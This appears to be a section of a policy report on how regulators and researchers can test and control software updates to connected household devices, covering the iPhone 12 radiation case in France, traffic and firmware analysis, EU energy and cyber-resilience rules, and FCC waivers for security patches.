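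Outside testers can measure an updated device and find things the maker concealed or never noticed. Like privacy law, testing works on devices of any age. Testers don't need the maker's permission, since anyone can buy a device such as a lamp.

### The iPhone 12 in France

The clearest case of an authority testing an update after sale concerns radio emissions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025) gives the fullest account. The Norwegian website Europalov reproduces it in English on its page *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025).

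Phones must keep the specific absorption rate (SAR), the rate at which the body absorbs energy from their radio signals, below set limits. The European standard's limit for hands and other limbs is 4 watts per kilogram (W/kg). Apple released the iPhone 12 in the EU in October 2020 with a declaration that cited this standard, after testing the phone with a notified body and finding it within the limit.

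The phone has a function called Body Detect, which treats movement as a sign that someone is holding or carrying the phone and reduces its transmission power. When the phone lies still, for example on a table, it can transmit more strongly.

In July 2022 the French radio agency, ANFR, measured 5.615 W/kg. Apple objected that the laboratory had clamped the phone tightly against a model of the body, so Body Detect had no movement to react to. ANFR answered that Apple's technical documentation mentioned neither a motion sensor nor a power control algorithm. The standard had no method for phones with such functions, so the two sides had to agree on one:

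1. In February 2023 Apple suggested holding the phone 1 mm away from the model and attaching a motor to shake it. ANFR refused, because exposure is probably highest in direct contact and nobody uses a phone with a motor attached.
2. In June Apple suggested direct contact, with the tester pressing the volume button every 20 seconds to create movement. ANFR accepted.
3. In August an accredited laboratory, CETECOM, used the second method and measured 5.74 W/kg, more than 40% above the limit.

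On 12 September 2023 ANFR ordered Apple to withdraw the iPhone 12 from the French market and threatened a recall (ANFR, *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12*, 2023). Apple then wrote an update that keeps the phone permanently in its lower-power state. The laboratory tested this software before its release and measured 3.94 W/kg (ANFR, *Apple iPhone 12*, 2023). Apple released the update on 25 October, and ANFR lifted the ban in mainland France the next day. The agency extended this to all French territory from 15 December (ANFR, *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France*).

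The fix worked only on phones connected to French networks. When ANFR simulated use elsewhere in the EU, the phone behaved as before. Ireland's regulator, ComReg, had objected to the French ban without testing a phone itself, relying on Apple's documents and test results. In August 2025 the Commission sided with France and found that a corrective update must work throughout the EU. It also rejected Apple's argument that testers needed the company's own tool to activate Body Detect, on the grounds that a tool with an undisclosed algorithm is unsuitable for independent testing.

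Apple maintains in *Understanding iPhone 12 and SAR testing* that the phone has always been safe and that the French method ignores a legitimate function. It has nevertheless used iOS 26 to extend the fix to all EU countries. The Star's *Apple to lower iPhone 12 radio power across EU* (2025) reported in September 2025 that the update was due within weeks, more than three years after the first failed measurement.

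ANFR measured the phone and reached the opposite conclusion from another authority that had reviewed the documents. This is a good argument for measuring devices, but no update caused the problem, since Apple says it had not changed the power control since launch. The original assessment had missed the problem, and the phone had been on sale for 21 months before it first failed an ANFR measurement.

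The case also shows that testing is much easier once the parties have agreed on a method. Agreeing on one took about a year, but the laboratory then confirmed that the update worked less than three weeks after the ban. However, ANFR could compare its results with a legal limit of 4 W/kg, and no similar number limits how much information a lamp may gather about a household.

ANFR tested 141 phones in the campaign that included the iPhone 12, and it publishes its SAR measurements as open data. Results like these help show how reliable makers' declarations are, but only for the property measured. A phone maker that assesses emissions accurately may still assess its data collection poorly. A campaign's failure rate also does not apply to the whole market unless the authority picks models at random, because targeting suspicious products makes declarations look less reliable than they are.

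### Recording network traffic

Outsiders most often test a device's data collection by recording its network traffic. A researcher connects the device to a router that copies its traffic, then uses the device according to a script. After an update, the researcher repeats the script and compares the recordings. Even if the device encrypts its messages, the recordings show which servers it contacts, when, and how much data it sends.

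In *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024), Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues used this method to study automatic content recognition (ACR) in Samsung and LG televisions in the UK and the US. They recorded an hour of traffic in each of six situations, including watching broadcast television, streaming from Netflix or YouTube, and using the set as a screen for a laptop or games console. They repeated this with the user logged in and logged out, and with tracking accepted and refused.

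The LG set contacted its ACR server every 15 seconds and the Samsung set every minute. According to LG's documentation, its set captures the screen every 10 milliseconds, so each transmission could cover about 1,500 captures. Both sets sent ACR traffic when they served only as a screen for another device, but they apparently did not send fingerprints of what people watched on Netflix or YouTube. ACR was also active on the makers' own free streaming channels in the US, but the researchers saw much less of it on those channels in the UK. A test in one country may therefore be a poor guide to how the same brand behaves in another.

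After the researchers opted out, all traffic to the ACR servers stopped. In Northeastern University's tests, however, a Samsung television still sent traffic consistent with ACR. The two groups may have tested different models or software versions, or identified ACR traffic differently. Anselmi and colleagues looked for server names containing "acr", which is reasonable for these two brands, but a maker could defeat that search by renaming a server. Neither result shows what Samsung's televisions will do after their next update. Finding out would require recording the same television's traffic before and after the update.

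Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, compared devices' traffic before and after firmware updates. They recorded traffic from 77 devices sold in China, ten of which received updates during the study. None of the ten sent data abroad before or after its update, and the number of outside companies they contacted hardly changed. Most encrypted more of their traffic afterwards. On a TP-Link camera, for example, the encrypted share rose from 65.75% to 72.56%.

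This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers had only 13 hours of recordings from after the updates, or about 80 minutes per device. They could easily have missed a function that runs once a night. A device can also send different data to the same servers. If the hypothetical bulb began sending a movement history to the server that already handled its remote control, the list of destinations would stay the same.

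A longer study shows how hard it is to interpret a change. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise 21 kinds of device from traffic recorded in late 2021, then tested it on two more years of traffic from the same kinds. Recognition got worse for 11 kinds, fell and recovered for four, and stayed steady for six, including the Philips Hue Bridge.

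Firmware updates can cause such changes, but so can changes to other software and to the network around the device. *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis* (2020) describes an earlier case, a camera whose traffic changed permanently after a firmware upgrade. Azizi and colleagues also built a detector for unusual traffic. In the first six months, it flagged about 29% of the connections that the software still matched to the right device. They wanted to keep recognition accurate, not to catch new functions, but anyone who used a similar detector to watch for new data collection would have to investigate many harmless changes.

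The tester also has to know that a device has been updated. In *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices*, Bradley and Barrera (2022) searched recordings of 55 devices for signs of updates. Only 35 had web traffic the researchers could read, and nine of those visibly checked for updates. Encryption hid any checks by the rest.

Some of the nine fetched firmware without any protection against tampering, which helped attackers as well as researchers. An Apple TV avoided this problem by checking a digital signature on the firmware it downloaded. The download was not encrypted, so outsiders could read the update, but they could not alter it without detection.

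### Comparing firmware versions

Researchers can examine a device's firmware to learn what the device could do, beyond what it sends in its traffic. They can unpack two versions and list the files, settings and permissions that differ. If a new version of a speaker's software gives an app permission to use the camera, the comparison can reveal this before the app uses it. WIRED also read code to find NameTag, the face-recognition function that Meta had not switched on.

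In *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025), Simhadri, Farrukh and two colleagues applied this method to more than 300 firmware versions for six virtual reality headsets from Meta and Pico. They mainly looked for missing security protections, but also examined how preinstalled apps' permissions changed. On several Meta headsets, the number of program files without a common protection against memory attacks rose to about 1,000 in early 2024, an increase that traffic recordings would almost certainly have missed. The researchers traced it to files whose names began with "libxplat", many of which Meta removed in later updates.

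Outsiders have difficulty getting hold of the firmware. Simhadri and Farrukh found the Meta versions in an online archive and recovered old download links for Pico through the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. They had to leave out makers such as HTC and Varjo, whose firmware wasn't publicly available. Without those archives, outsiders could not have reconstructed the firmware history of the Meta and Pico headsets either.

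Comparing files also takes judgement. A program can be almost entirely rewritten and still do the same job, while a one-line change can make a device start recording. The comparison shows which parts of the code changed, but someone with the right skills still has to work out what the new code does.

### Public logs of every release

A public log would make the history and the comparison more reliable. For each firmware release, the maker would publish the version number and the hash, a short number computed from the file. The log would be append-only, so the maker could add entries but could not change or remove old ones without outsiders noticing. Devices would install only versions listed in it. Web browsers already use such logs for the certificates that identify websites, and Google keeps one for the system software of its Pixel phones.

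The main benefit is that a maker could not secretly send special firmware to one household. The device would reject a file missing from the log, and if the maker added the file, researchers would see an extra version and could ask what it was for. This answers the earlier objection that an update server can send testers a different file.

Testers can't tell from a hash what the firmware does, so the maker would also have to publish the file or give it to them. A log of firmware would miss a dormant function that the maker turned on by changing a setting, unless the log covered settings too.

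A home router could keep a simpler private record. *Baseline Functionality for Security and Control of Commodity IoT Devices* (Miettinen, van Oorschot and Sadeghi, 2018) proposes a "Guardian", a program on the router that lists each device's firmware version and available updates. The Guardian would note whether an update was for security, stability or new functions, and the owner could accept or reject the update independently of the maker. This would give owners a real choice if the device cooperated and the maker described the update honestly.

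Makers' privacy policies need archiving as well, because a tester who finds new data collection will want to know what the policy said at the time. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) examined 49 apps and found that 34 had changed their policies within the past year and 41 offered no access to earlier policy versions.

### Lists of permitted connections

RFC 8520, a technical standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2019, takes a more preventive approach. It defines the Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD), a file in which the maker lists the connections a device needs. It works like this:

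1. When the device joins a network, it provides a web address for its MUD file.
2. A program on the router or elsewhere in the network downloads the file and checks the maker's signature.
3. The program turns the list into rules. A bulb might be allowed to contact the maker's control server and update server, but nothing else.
4. The router blocks all other connections.

If an update made the bulb send data directly to an advertising company, the router would block the connection until the maker added the company to the list. Anyone who kept old copies of the list could see the addition, and comparing two short lists is much easier than comparing two firmware versions.

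But the maker writes the list and can make it as broad as it likes. The rules also cover only the connection, not what the device sends through it. A television that already contacts its maker's servers could start sending them viewing data without any change to its MUD file, and the maker could then pass the data on.

If a maker provides no file, others can write a list based on the device's normal traffic. The network must then recognise the device to apply the right list, and Azizi and colleagues' results suggest that this recognition needs regular maintenance.

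### Continuous tests from inside a mobile network

Researchers usually test a device once and publish the results. In *CERTIoT-6G*, Lempesis, Palmese and colleagues (2026) propose continuous testing built into the mobile network. Their system sits where a device's data leaves the network for the internet. It identifies a new device from its first 30 seconds of traffic, chooses suitable tests and produces a report that links each result to legal requirements, including those of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA).

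Some tests only observe traffic, while others attack the device, for instance by flooding it with messages or guessing passwords. The researchers tried the system on three commercial devices connected to a 5G test network at Karlstad University in Sweden:

| Test | Camera | Smart light | Environmental sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypts all its traffic | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Sends no readable personal information | Fail | Pass | Pass |
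| Rejects an interceptor posing as its server | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Ignores replayed commands | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Keeps working during a flood of messages | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Recovers after the flood | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Has no unnecessary open ports | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Resists password guessing | Not applicable | Pass | Not applicable |

An attacker who had recorded the command to turn the light off could send it again, and the light would turn off.

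Three devices are far too few to estimate how common such flaws are. The results show that products can reach the market with basic weaknesses, but they don't prove that any maker's declaration was false, because the CRA's main requirements don't apply yet. Jin and colleagues also found weaknesses in a larger Chinese sample, where 23 of the 40 devices they tested did not properly check the certificates that identify a server.

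Lempesis and colleagues say automation could cut the time for a compliance decision from months to under 48 hours. Running the tests added less than 10 milliseconds of delay to other traffic on the network. All the researchers are affiliated with Mulini, the company whose cloud service coordinates the system, so they have an interest in its success. They also didn't compare any device before and after an update, the comparison that matters most here.

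The design has two other limits. Most household devices connect through Wi-Fi, so a mobile operator wouldn't see them individually as it saw the three in the experiment. Flooding a customer's security camera with messages may also disable it for a while, so the operator would presumably need the customer's permission.

The choice of tests matters even more. The system looks for personal information only in data it can read, so a television that tracked its owner's viewing and encrypted everything properly could pass all eight tests.

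### Changes that outside tests miss

The hypothetical bulb shows where each method fails. The table is for a case in which the tester can obtain and unpack the firmware, and the public log covers firmware but not settings.

| Change | Traffic recording | Firmware comparison | Public log | MUD file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New firmware sends a movement history to the maker's usual server | More or differently timed messages, with unreadable contents | New code | A new version | No change |
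| New firmware detects movement but sends nothing to the maker | Little or nothing on the internet connection | New code | A new version | No change |
| A setting turns on the dormant microphone to detect claps | Perhaps one short message from the maker | No difference, though a full analysis could find the old code | Nothing | No change |
| The maker's server works out sleeping hours from old on/off messages | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No change |

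Outside testing is weakest for the case in the last row of the table. An authority would have to inspect the maker's servers or its contracts with data buyers, because a researcher with a router has access to neither.

Researchers can sometimes get around encryption by placing themselves between the device and its server, as Lempesis and colleagues did with the light. But this works only if the device fails to verify the server's identity, so a well-secured product blocks researchers as well as attackers. Makers could give accredited testers a way to read the traffic from a test unit without weakening security for everyone else. The tester would then have to check that the test unit behaved like those in shops.

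A device also needs no special hardware to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests, and the corrected iPhone 12 reduced its power in France but not in Germany while running the same version of iOS. A careful tester would therefore use ordinary units bought in several countries, leave them running for weeks and avoid predictable test scripts, all of which costs money.

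### The cost of repeated tests

One round of Anselmi and colleagues' tests covered six situations, four combinations of login and privacy settings, two brands and two countries. At an hour per test, that makes 96 hours of recordings. Scripts automated most of the work, but people still had to interpret the results.

Simhadri and Farrukh's collection contains 151 firmware versions for the Quest 2 headset from a little over four years, or about three a month. If a television were updated that often, repeating the tests for one television in one country would take 72 hours of recordings a month. Some of the testing can't be automated. Lempesis and colleagues cite research in which common tools could perform only 52% of the network tests in a European standard for connected devices, and more advanced tools could perform 70%.

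Salayma asks who would issue security certificates for devices, what checks they would be based on and what they would cost. The same questions apply to repeated testing. Public research grants supported both the television study and CERTIoT-6G, but grants are meant for new findings, and testing the same lamp every month for ten years produces few new findings. Consumer groups can test popular products, but they can hardly test every update. Makers have the money to pay for testing, but a laboratory that depends on them for business has a reason not to upset them.

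A small levy on each device sold could avoid that conflict if an authority collected the money and chose what to test. The authority could pick updates at random, without telling makers which ones, so that every maker would have some reason to expect a check even if the budget were modest. Buyers would probably pay most of the cost through higher prices.

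## Which updates should trigger a new check

Even an authority with money for random tests can't examine every update, and no maker will reassess a whole television after correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. Each system described so far therefore has a rule for deciding which changes require a new check. The same update can require one under one rule but not another, because lawmakers wrote each rule to protect a different property of the device.

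Under US radio rules, which protect the airwaves, a change is minor if it does not "degrade the characteristics reported by the manufacturer", a definition quoted in the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), the question is whether an update introduces a new security risk or intended purpose. The FDA considers whether it significantly affects a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under privacy law, the question is whether it introduces a new purpose for personal data.

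The rules also differ in what the update is compared with. A radio laboratory compares its measurements with those used to certify the device, while a maker under the CRA compares the update with its own risk assessment. Medical and privacy rules depend heavily on purpose, which the company describes itself. Measurements are the hardest to dispute, and an EU rule for television updates relies on them.

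### The energy rule for televisions

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2021* (2019) sets energy requirements for televisions, computer monitors and other electronic displays. Article 6 limits what an update may do:

- It may not worsen the display's energy consumption or any other value the maker declared, unless the owner explicitly agreed before the update.
- An owner who rejects the update must not suffer any change in performance.
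- It may never make the display break the energy requirements that applied when the maker declared conformity, even if the owner agrees.

The same article prohibits products that recognise a test and behave better during it. To check a television's power consumption, a national authority proceeds as follows:

1. It takes one set and puts it in its "normal configuration", the setting that the maker recommends during set-up or chooses at the factory.
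2. It plays a standard ten-minute video and measures the average power.
3. It compares the result with the declared value. The measurement may be up to 7% higher, so a set declared at 57 watts passes if it uses no more than about 61.
4. If the set fails, the authority tests three more and takes their average. If that is also too high, the model fails, and the authority informs the Commission and the other member states.

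To enforce the rule on updates, an authority would have to run this test on a set with the new software. The rule is clearly worded, but a violation could be hard to prove. For example, the set declared at 57 watts might have used only 52 when new, and an update might raise this to 60. Article 6 prohibits this 15% increase without consent, but the set would still pass the ordinary check against the declared value. The authority would notice the increase only if it had also measured the set with the old software, so it would need to keep an unmodified set or obtain the old firmware and a way to install it.

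Even so, the maker can't avoid this rule through its description of an update, because the description doesn't change the device's measured power use. The rule also protects people who refuse the update more directly than any of the product rules in the earlier sections.

Energy use is a poor measure of data collection, however. Reading a few pixels and sending them to a server probably uses far less than the 4 watts of tolerance in the example. A function that ran in standby would be easier to detect, because the tolerance is only 0.1 watts for a television that declares 1 watt or less in standby. But some sensing saves energy. The regulation requires a television to switch itself off four hours after someone last used it, or within one hour if it has an active presence sensor and detects no movement. An update that added radio sensing to detect movement could improve the television's energy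 performance while also allowing the television to monitor the room.

### Five updates under five tests

The table applies the tests to five updates like those in earlier sections. It assumes that the updates arrive after the CRA's main obligations begin in December 2027 and that the original risk assessments did not cover the new functions. The television maker uses automatic content recognition (ACR) for advertising, and the bulb maker receives a history of movements. The face-recognition code is in an app, like Meta's NameTag, and nobody can switch it on yet.

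"Yes" means the rule requires the maker to act before using the new function, for example by repeating an assessment, applying to an authority or asking for consent. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on how the rule is interpreted.

| Update | US radio rules | CRA | Medical-device test | EU display energy rule | Privacy law on new purposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACR on sold televisions | No. Reading the screen leaves the radio signal unchanged. | Yes.* Audience measurement is a new purpose with a new flow of data. | No. It has no medical purpose. | No.* It probably uses too little power to matter. | Yes. Advertising is a new purpose and requires consent. |
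| Radio sensing in bulbs | No. The bulbs send the same signals as before. | Yes.* A stolen movement history is a risk the maker had not assessed. | No. Noticing someone in a room is not a medical function. | No. The regulation does not cover bulbs. | Yes.* Monitoring movement goes beyond controlling a lamp. |
| Inactive face-recognition code | No. Unused code transmits nothing. | No.* The purpose and the data flows have not changed yet. | No. It has no medical purpose. | No. Code that never runs uses no power. | No.* The code does not yet process anyone's data. |
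| Hearing-aid function | No. Processing sound differently does not alter the radio signal. | Unclear.* The purpose changes, but the CRA leaves medical devices to their own law. | Yes. Helping people with hearing loss is a medical purpose. | No. Earbuds are not displays. | Yes.* Hearing levels are health data, which playing music did not require. |
| Plain security patch | No. It leaves the radio signal unchanged. | No. It reduces risk and leaves the purpose alone. | No.* A fix that does nothing else should not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. | No.* It would count only if a display used noticeably more power afterwards. | No.* Closing a hole supports a service the owner already uses. |

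The radio and energy rules do not apply to the new function in any of these five cases. Privacy law covers the most cases, but the maker usually decides for itself whether it has complied. An outside body would normally review only the hearing-aid function before release.

No test clearly covers the inactive face-recognition code. Meta could not have relied much on the code being in an app, because the European Commission's draft guidance on the CRA treats a fitness wearable and the phone app that displays its measurements as a single product, and camera glasses that depend on an app are similar. Meta could have argued more strongly that the code did nothing. But a cautious assessor might answer that an attacker who took control of the phone could use the face-recognition models already on it, so even then it is debatable whether the update needed a new check.

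The security patch needs no new check under any of the five tests, but the energy rule does not exempt security updates. If stronger encryption raised a television's declared standby consumption from 0.9 to 1.1 watts, the maker would need the owner's consent.

Two tests can also give different answers about the same update. The Commission's draft counts a new export of unencrypted diagnostic logs as a substantial modification, but UK privacy law might not require the maker to get the owner's consent for it. The law requires no consent when access to the data is strictly necessary, and the ICO explains in its *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* that the final guidance clarifies when access to diagnostic data may qualify. The two answers are compatible because a company can have a good reason to collect logs and still protect them badly.

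### Proposals for a sensing or data trigger

None of the five tests depends directly on whether an update lets the device sense or report something new. Regulators and researchers have suggested parts of such a test, mostly for other purposes.

One of the 13 respondents to the ICO's consultation on smart devices proposed scoring categories of products by the type of data they process, the sensitivity of what a company can infer from it, and how likely several people are to use the product. The ICO saw some value in scoring but thought that companies or outside providers might do it better. The respondent proposed the scores for classifying products, but they could also be used for updates. A lamp that gained radio sensing would score higher on all three criteria, and a move to a higher tier could trigger a new check. Leaving the scoring to makers would weaken the idea, since the company that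 wanted to release the update would also decide the product's tier.

The EU's AI Act already contains something like a list of sensitive functions. According to Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026), a connected product may face extra obligations if it recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features. A camera that gained emotion recognition through an update could come under new rules even if its hardware and maker stayed the same. Such a list is easy to apply but goes out of date. Lewis Silkin also notes that the EU has no equivalent of the ICO's guidance for smart devices, and that the closest predecessor is a 2014 opinion that predates the GDPR.

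Sensing without a camera or microphone needs its own safeguards because there is no lens for people to notice. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing, recommends collecting only the data a function needs, telling people when sensing is active, and giving them physical and digital ways to turn it off. It also says that detecting whether a room is occupied may not require detailed tracking of movement. This suggests a useful threshold for a new check, because an update that went from detecting occupancy to tracking movement would exceed what the original function needed.

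The researcher Francesco Restuccia has suggested letting people opt out of Wi-Fi sensing by nearby devices, according to *How a 30-year-old technology*, an article from Private Internet Access, which sells privacy software. This would help neighbours and visitors, but the system would have to detect people reliably before it could leave them out, so an opt-out might require more sensing than it prevented.

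The FCC instead distinguishes updates by why the maker releases them. Its waiver of the ban on changes to robots and inverters on the Covered List runs until at least January 2029 and allows software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including security patches and updates that keep a device compatible with other systems. Read strictly, the waiver lets the maker of a robot vacuum fix a vulnerability but not add a function that counts the people in a room. But the FCC also describes the waiver as covering all updates that ensure "continued functionality", a phrase that a maker could interpret broadly.

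A trigger for sensing would work better with a fixed point of comparison, as in the energy rule. The maker could declare before sale what the product senses, whom it can sense, what it sends and what the company works out from the data. For the hypothetical bulb, the declaration might change like this:

| Declared item | Firmware 1.0 | Firmware 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it senses | Nothing, though it has an inactive microphone | Movement, from radio signals |
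| Whom it can sense | Nobody | Anyone in range, possibly including neighbours |
| What it sends to the maker | When someone switches it on or off | The same, plus when it detects movement |
| What the maker works out | Nothing | When the home is empty |

Any change that added to a row would trigger a new check. The other parts of the energy rule would also work well here. The maker would have to ask the owner before making a change, and the bulb would have to work as before if the owner refused. The law could prohibit some changes even with the owner's agreement, such as one that let the bulb identify people in the flat next door.

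Sensing is hard to regulate because it has no unit like the watt. A maker could declare from the start that a product collects "environmental information" and then argue that almost no later addition was new. An authority could prevent this by prescribing a list of specific answers, as food law prescribes the lines on a nutrition label. It would also have to set a threshold that exempts trivial changes, or adding the battery level to a crash report would trigger the same procedure as switching on a microphone.

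### Better accuracy from the same sensor

An update can make a device reveal much more about people without changing its sensor or the type of data it collects. Software that uses fluctuations in a radio signal to detect movement near a lamp might later use the same kind of signal to count the people in the room or recognise one of them by the way they walk.

Experts cited by Wi-Fi NOW, an industry news site, say Wi-Fi sensing can show basic movement, its rough position in a room and whether a person or a pet caused it, but hardly anything else. They expect this to remain true well into the future. The industry's reassurance deserves some caution because Wi-Fi NOW features Taj Manku, the chief executive of Cognitive Systems, which sells Wi-Fi sensing. The article from Private Internet Access reports that research has focused on making the sensing more accurate, with little regard for security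 and privacy.

An update should trigger a new check when it lets the device determine something new about people, such as how many are in the room or who they are. A gain in accuracy alone should not always trigger one. If a bulb detects a person in 99 of 100 trials, up from 95, the light turns on more reliably and nobody loses much privacy. The ICO's *Draft guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2025) makes a similar distinction for biometric data, which gets special protection only when a company uses it to identify someone.

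An update that increases a device's sensing range should also trigger a new check, even if the device still detects the same kind of thing. For example, an update that makes a bulb more sensitive may cause it to start detecting the neighbours.

### A change on the server

Data can become more sensitive even when the device and its firmware stay the same. The ICO's draft gives the example of a fitness tracker that counts steps. The count alone is unlikely to be health data, since a low number may only mean that the user left the tracker at home. But if an insurer uses it to predict the user's health and set a premium, the count is likely to be health data.

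A check triggered only by new firmware or new hardware would miss a change to a server program that the device relies on. The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers such a program only if the product needs it for one of its functions. The manufacturer must also have developed the program or taken responsibility for its development, according to SCHUTZWERK's account of the final guidance. Renting the server from another company doesn't affect whether the manufacturer's own program is covered.

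The CRA would probably cover a sleep report produced by software that the bulb's maker wrote, but it might not cover one produced by another company's standard analysis service, even though both reports would reveal just as much about the household. A sensing declaration would treat both alike if it covered what the maker works out from the data as well as what the device sends. Outside testers could not verify what the maker works out, so that part of the declaration would depend on audits and penalties for false statements.

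### A function that is off by default

Makers can argue that a new function, such as Ring's face recognition, needs no check if it stays off until the owner turns it on. The EU energy test works roughly this way, because the authority measures a television in its normal configuration. A feature that uses a lot of power would not affect the result if it is off in that configuration.

The argument is reasonable for electricity, because the owner who turns on the feature also pays the bill. It is weaker for sensing, where the feature may harm other people. A later update could also turn the feature on by default, and a trigger based only on new capabilities would miss this because the capability was already there. A change of default should therefore count as a change in its own right.

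Repeated requests can have a similar effect. An owner who refused a function might later accept it just to stop the pop-ups. According to the ICO's final guidance, consent is unlikely to be valid if a company asks for it repeatedly or in quick succession.

It would make sense to check a function when owners can first switch it on, and to require only a public record of code that nobody can use yet. Reviewing unfinished code would waste effort on functions that the maker might abandon. With such a record, the senators who wrote to Meta in March 2026 about its plans for face recognition could have asked about the NameTag code itself.

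### Counting what each test would catch

The five updates in the table are useful for comparing the rules, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often each test would require a check. Measuring that would take a large sample of real updates from many makers. Several reviewers would independently apply each test to every update, and a laboratory would separately determine which updates added sensing or data collection.

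Invented numbers show what the results could decide. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 updates added sensing or data collection:

| | Broad test | Narrow test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant updates caught | 18 | 10 |
| Relevant updates missed | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless updates sent for review | 180 | 10 |
| Total reviews | 198 | 20 |

The broad test finds eight additional relevant updates but requires 178 more reviews, or about 22 for each additional update found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the missed cases are as well as how many there are. The extra reviews would be justified if one of the eight updates tracked viewing in ten million homes, but not if all eight only added a harmless temperature reading.

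The study should also measure how often reviewers agree. Two laboratories that measure the same television's power should get nearly the same result, but two lawyers might disagree about whether a lamp with a motion alert is still a lamp. If reviewers often disagreed about the CRA test, honest makers would also struggle to apply it, and careless makers could use the disagreement as an excuse for skipping a new check.

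Researchers have already collected more than 300 firmware versions for virtual reality headsets, although headsets may not be typical of household devices. US records are less helpful because makers generally file nothing for Class I changes. In the EU, market surveillance authorities could choose a random sample of products and request the files that makers must keep under the CRA from December 2027. They could then publish how many updates the makers had classified as substantial. If an authority also tested those products, it could find out how many of the updates classified as not substantial had added a new way to observe the people who live with the products.

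## Whether checking updates delays security fixes

A device with a known security flaw stays open to attack while the fix waits for approval. If one update contains both a patch and a new function, a reviewer who holds back the function also holds back the patch. Phone makers in India raised a similar objection. The best-documented case is a US radio rule that barred security patches for whole categories of devices already in use. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to start waiving the rule within a month after it took effect.

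### The FCC rule and its waivers

On 28 October 2025 the FCC tightened its rules for equipment on the Covered List of national security risks. Congress had told the agency to stop approving applications for such equipment. Many firmware updates are Class I permissive changes, for which the maker files no application. The FCC reasoned that even these changes are "approved by rule", because its rules permit them in advance, and it withdrew that approval for listed equipment. The ban therefore covered updates that no official would have reviewed, including security patches.

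The agency does not seem to have considered patches. It found no substantial costs and stressed that people could keep the equipment they had, but it did not mention that this equipment would stop receiving fixes.

On 22 December the FCC extended the list from named companies to all foreign-made drones. The new rule took effect four days later, on the date the FCC (2025) had set in November, and makers that nobody had accused of anything could no longer lawfully patch drones they had already sold. The first waiver came 26 days after the rule took effect. None of the FCC's notices mentions a patch that a maker held back during that time, so it is unknown whether the wait did any harm.

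| Date of waiver (2026) | Products | Software changes allowed | Until at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 January | Drones and their critical components | Class I | 1 January 2027 |
| 23 March | Home routers | Class I | 1 March 2027 |
| 8 May | Drones, components and routers | Classes I and II | 1 January 2029 |
| 28 July | Robots and power inverters | Classes I and II | 1 January 2029 |

In January the FCC justified the waiver for drones by arguing that their safety and security features "uniquely" supported one. Two months later it gave routers the same waiver on the day it listed them, and in July it did the same for robots and inverters.

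Without a waiver, the router listing would have affected nearly every home network in the country. *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (Hively, 2026) indicates how few models could have escaped the listing. The extension in May followed a letter from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, according to Smalley's *FCC pushes ban on security updates for foreign-made routers, drones to 2029*. Smalley also points out that blocking security updates creates new risks.

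The Chinese drone maker DJI had told the FCC that a blanket ban would end up "making the equipment and U.S. airspace less safe". An association of vehicle suppliers asked for an explicit exemption for routine over-the-air updates, including those that carry out recalls. Both have a commercial interest in light rules, but they were right about the problem. The FCC answered in its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted on 22 July, that limited waivers could deal with such concerns. It also proposed a permanent exception for updates that reduce harm to consumers. The comment period ended in September, and the permanent rules were still pending on 27 October, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

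The July order is stricter with companies named on the list, which must now apply for full certification for every change, even to a product that is not itself listed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, supported this as a way to prevent tampering after authorization. The FCC has also asked whether the permanent exception should exclude equipment that is listed because of who made it. If it does, listed Huawei equipment would stop getting patches while foreign-made routers still got them, and the equipment the government trusts least would have the most unpatched security holes.

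### What the waivers allow

The waivers cover updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including any that ensure "continued functionality". For a foreign-made home router, that would work out roughly like this:

| Update | Does it fit the waiver? |
| --- | --- |
| A patch for a security flaw | Yes, this is one of the FCC's examples |
| A change that keeps the router working with a new operating system | Yes, this is the other example |
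| A repair for a fault that makes the router restart | Probably, since it preserves an existing function |
| Motion sensing, like the function Comcast offered in 2025 | Probably not, since the router works without it |
| One package with a patch and motion sensing | Unclear |
| Software that takes a software-defined radio outside its approved parameters | No |

The last row follows from Pillsbury's reading that Class III changes remain prohibited unless the product gets a conditional approval.

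In practice, the maker decides whether an update fits. It files nothing for a Class I change, so the FCC could object only if it learned of the update some other way. For a Class II change, the maker files test results, which cover the radio's performance but give little indication of whether anybody needed the update. The maker must also wait for an acknowledgement before marketing the changed equipment. The FCC defines marketing as selling, leasing and related steps, so the wait arguably does not apply to a patch for a router already in someone's home.

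The July proposal includes a better test, but only for hardware. A maker could replace a component if the change "does not enhance the device's capability or alter its intended use". For software, the FCC would allow patches, compatibility updates and anything else needed to maintain existing functions, but it has not proposed to forbid new capabilities bundled with those updates. Applying the hardware condition to software would settle the unclear row in the table.

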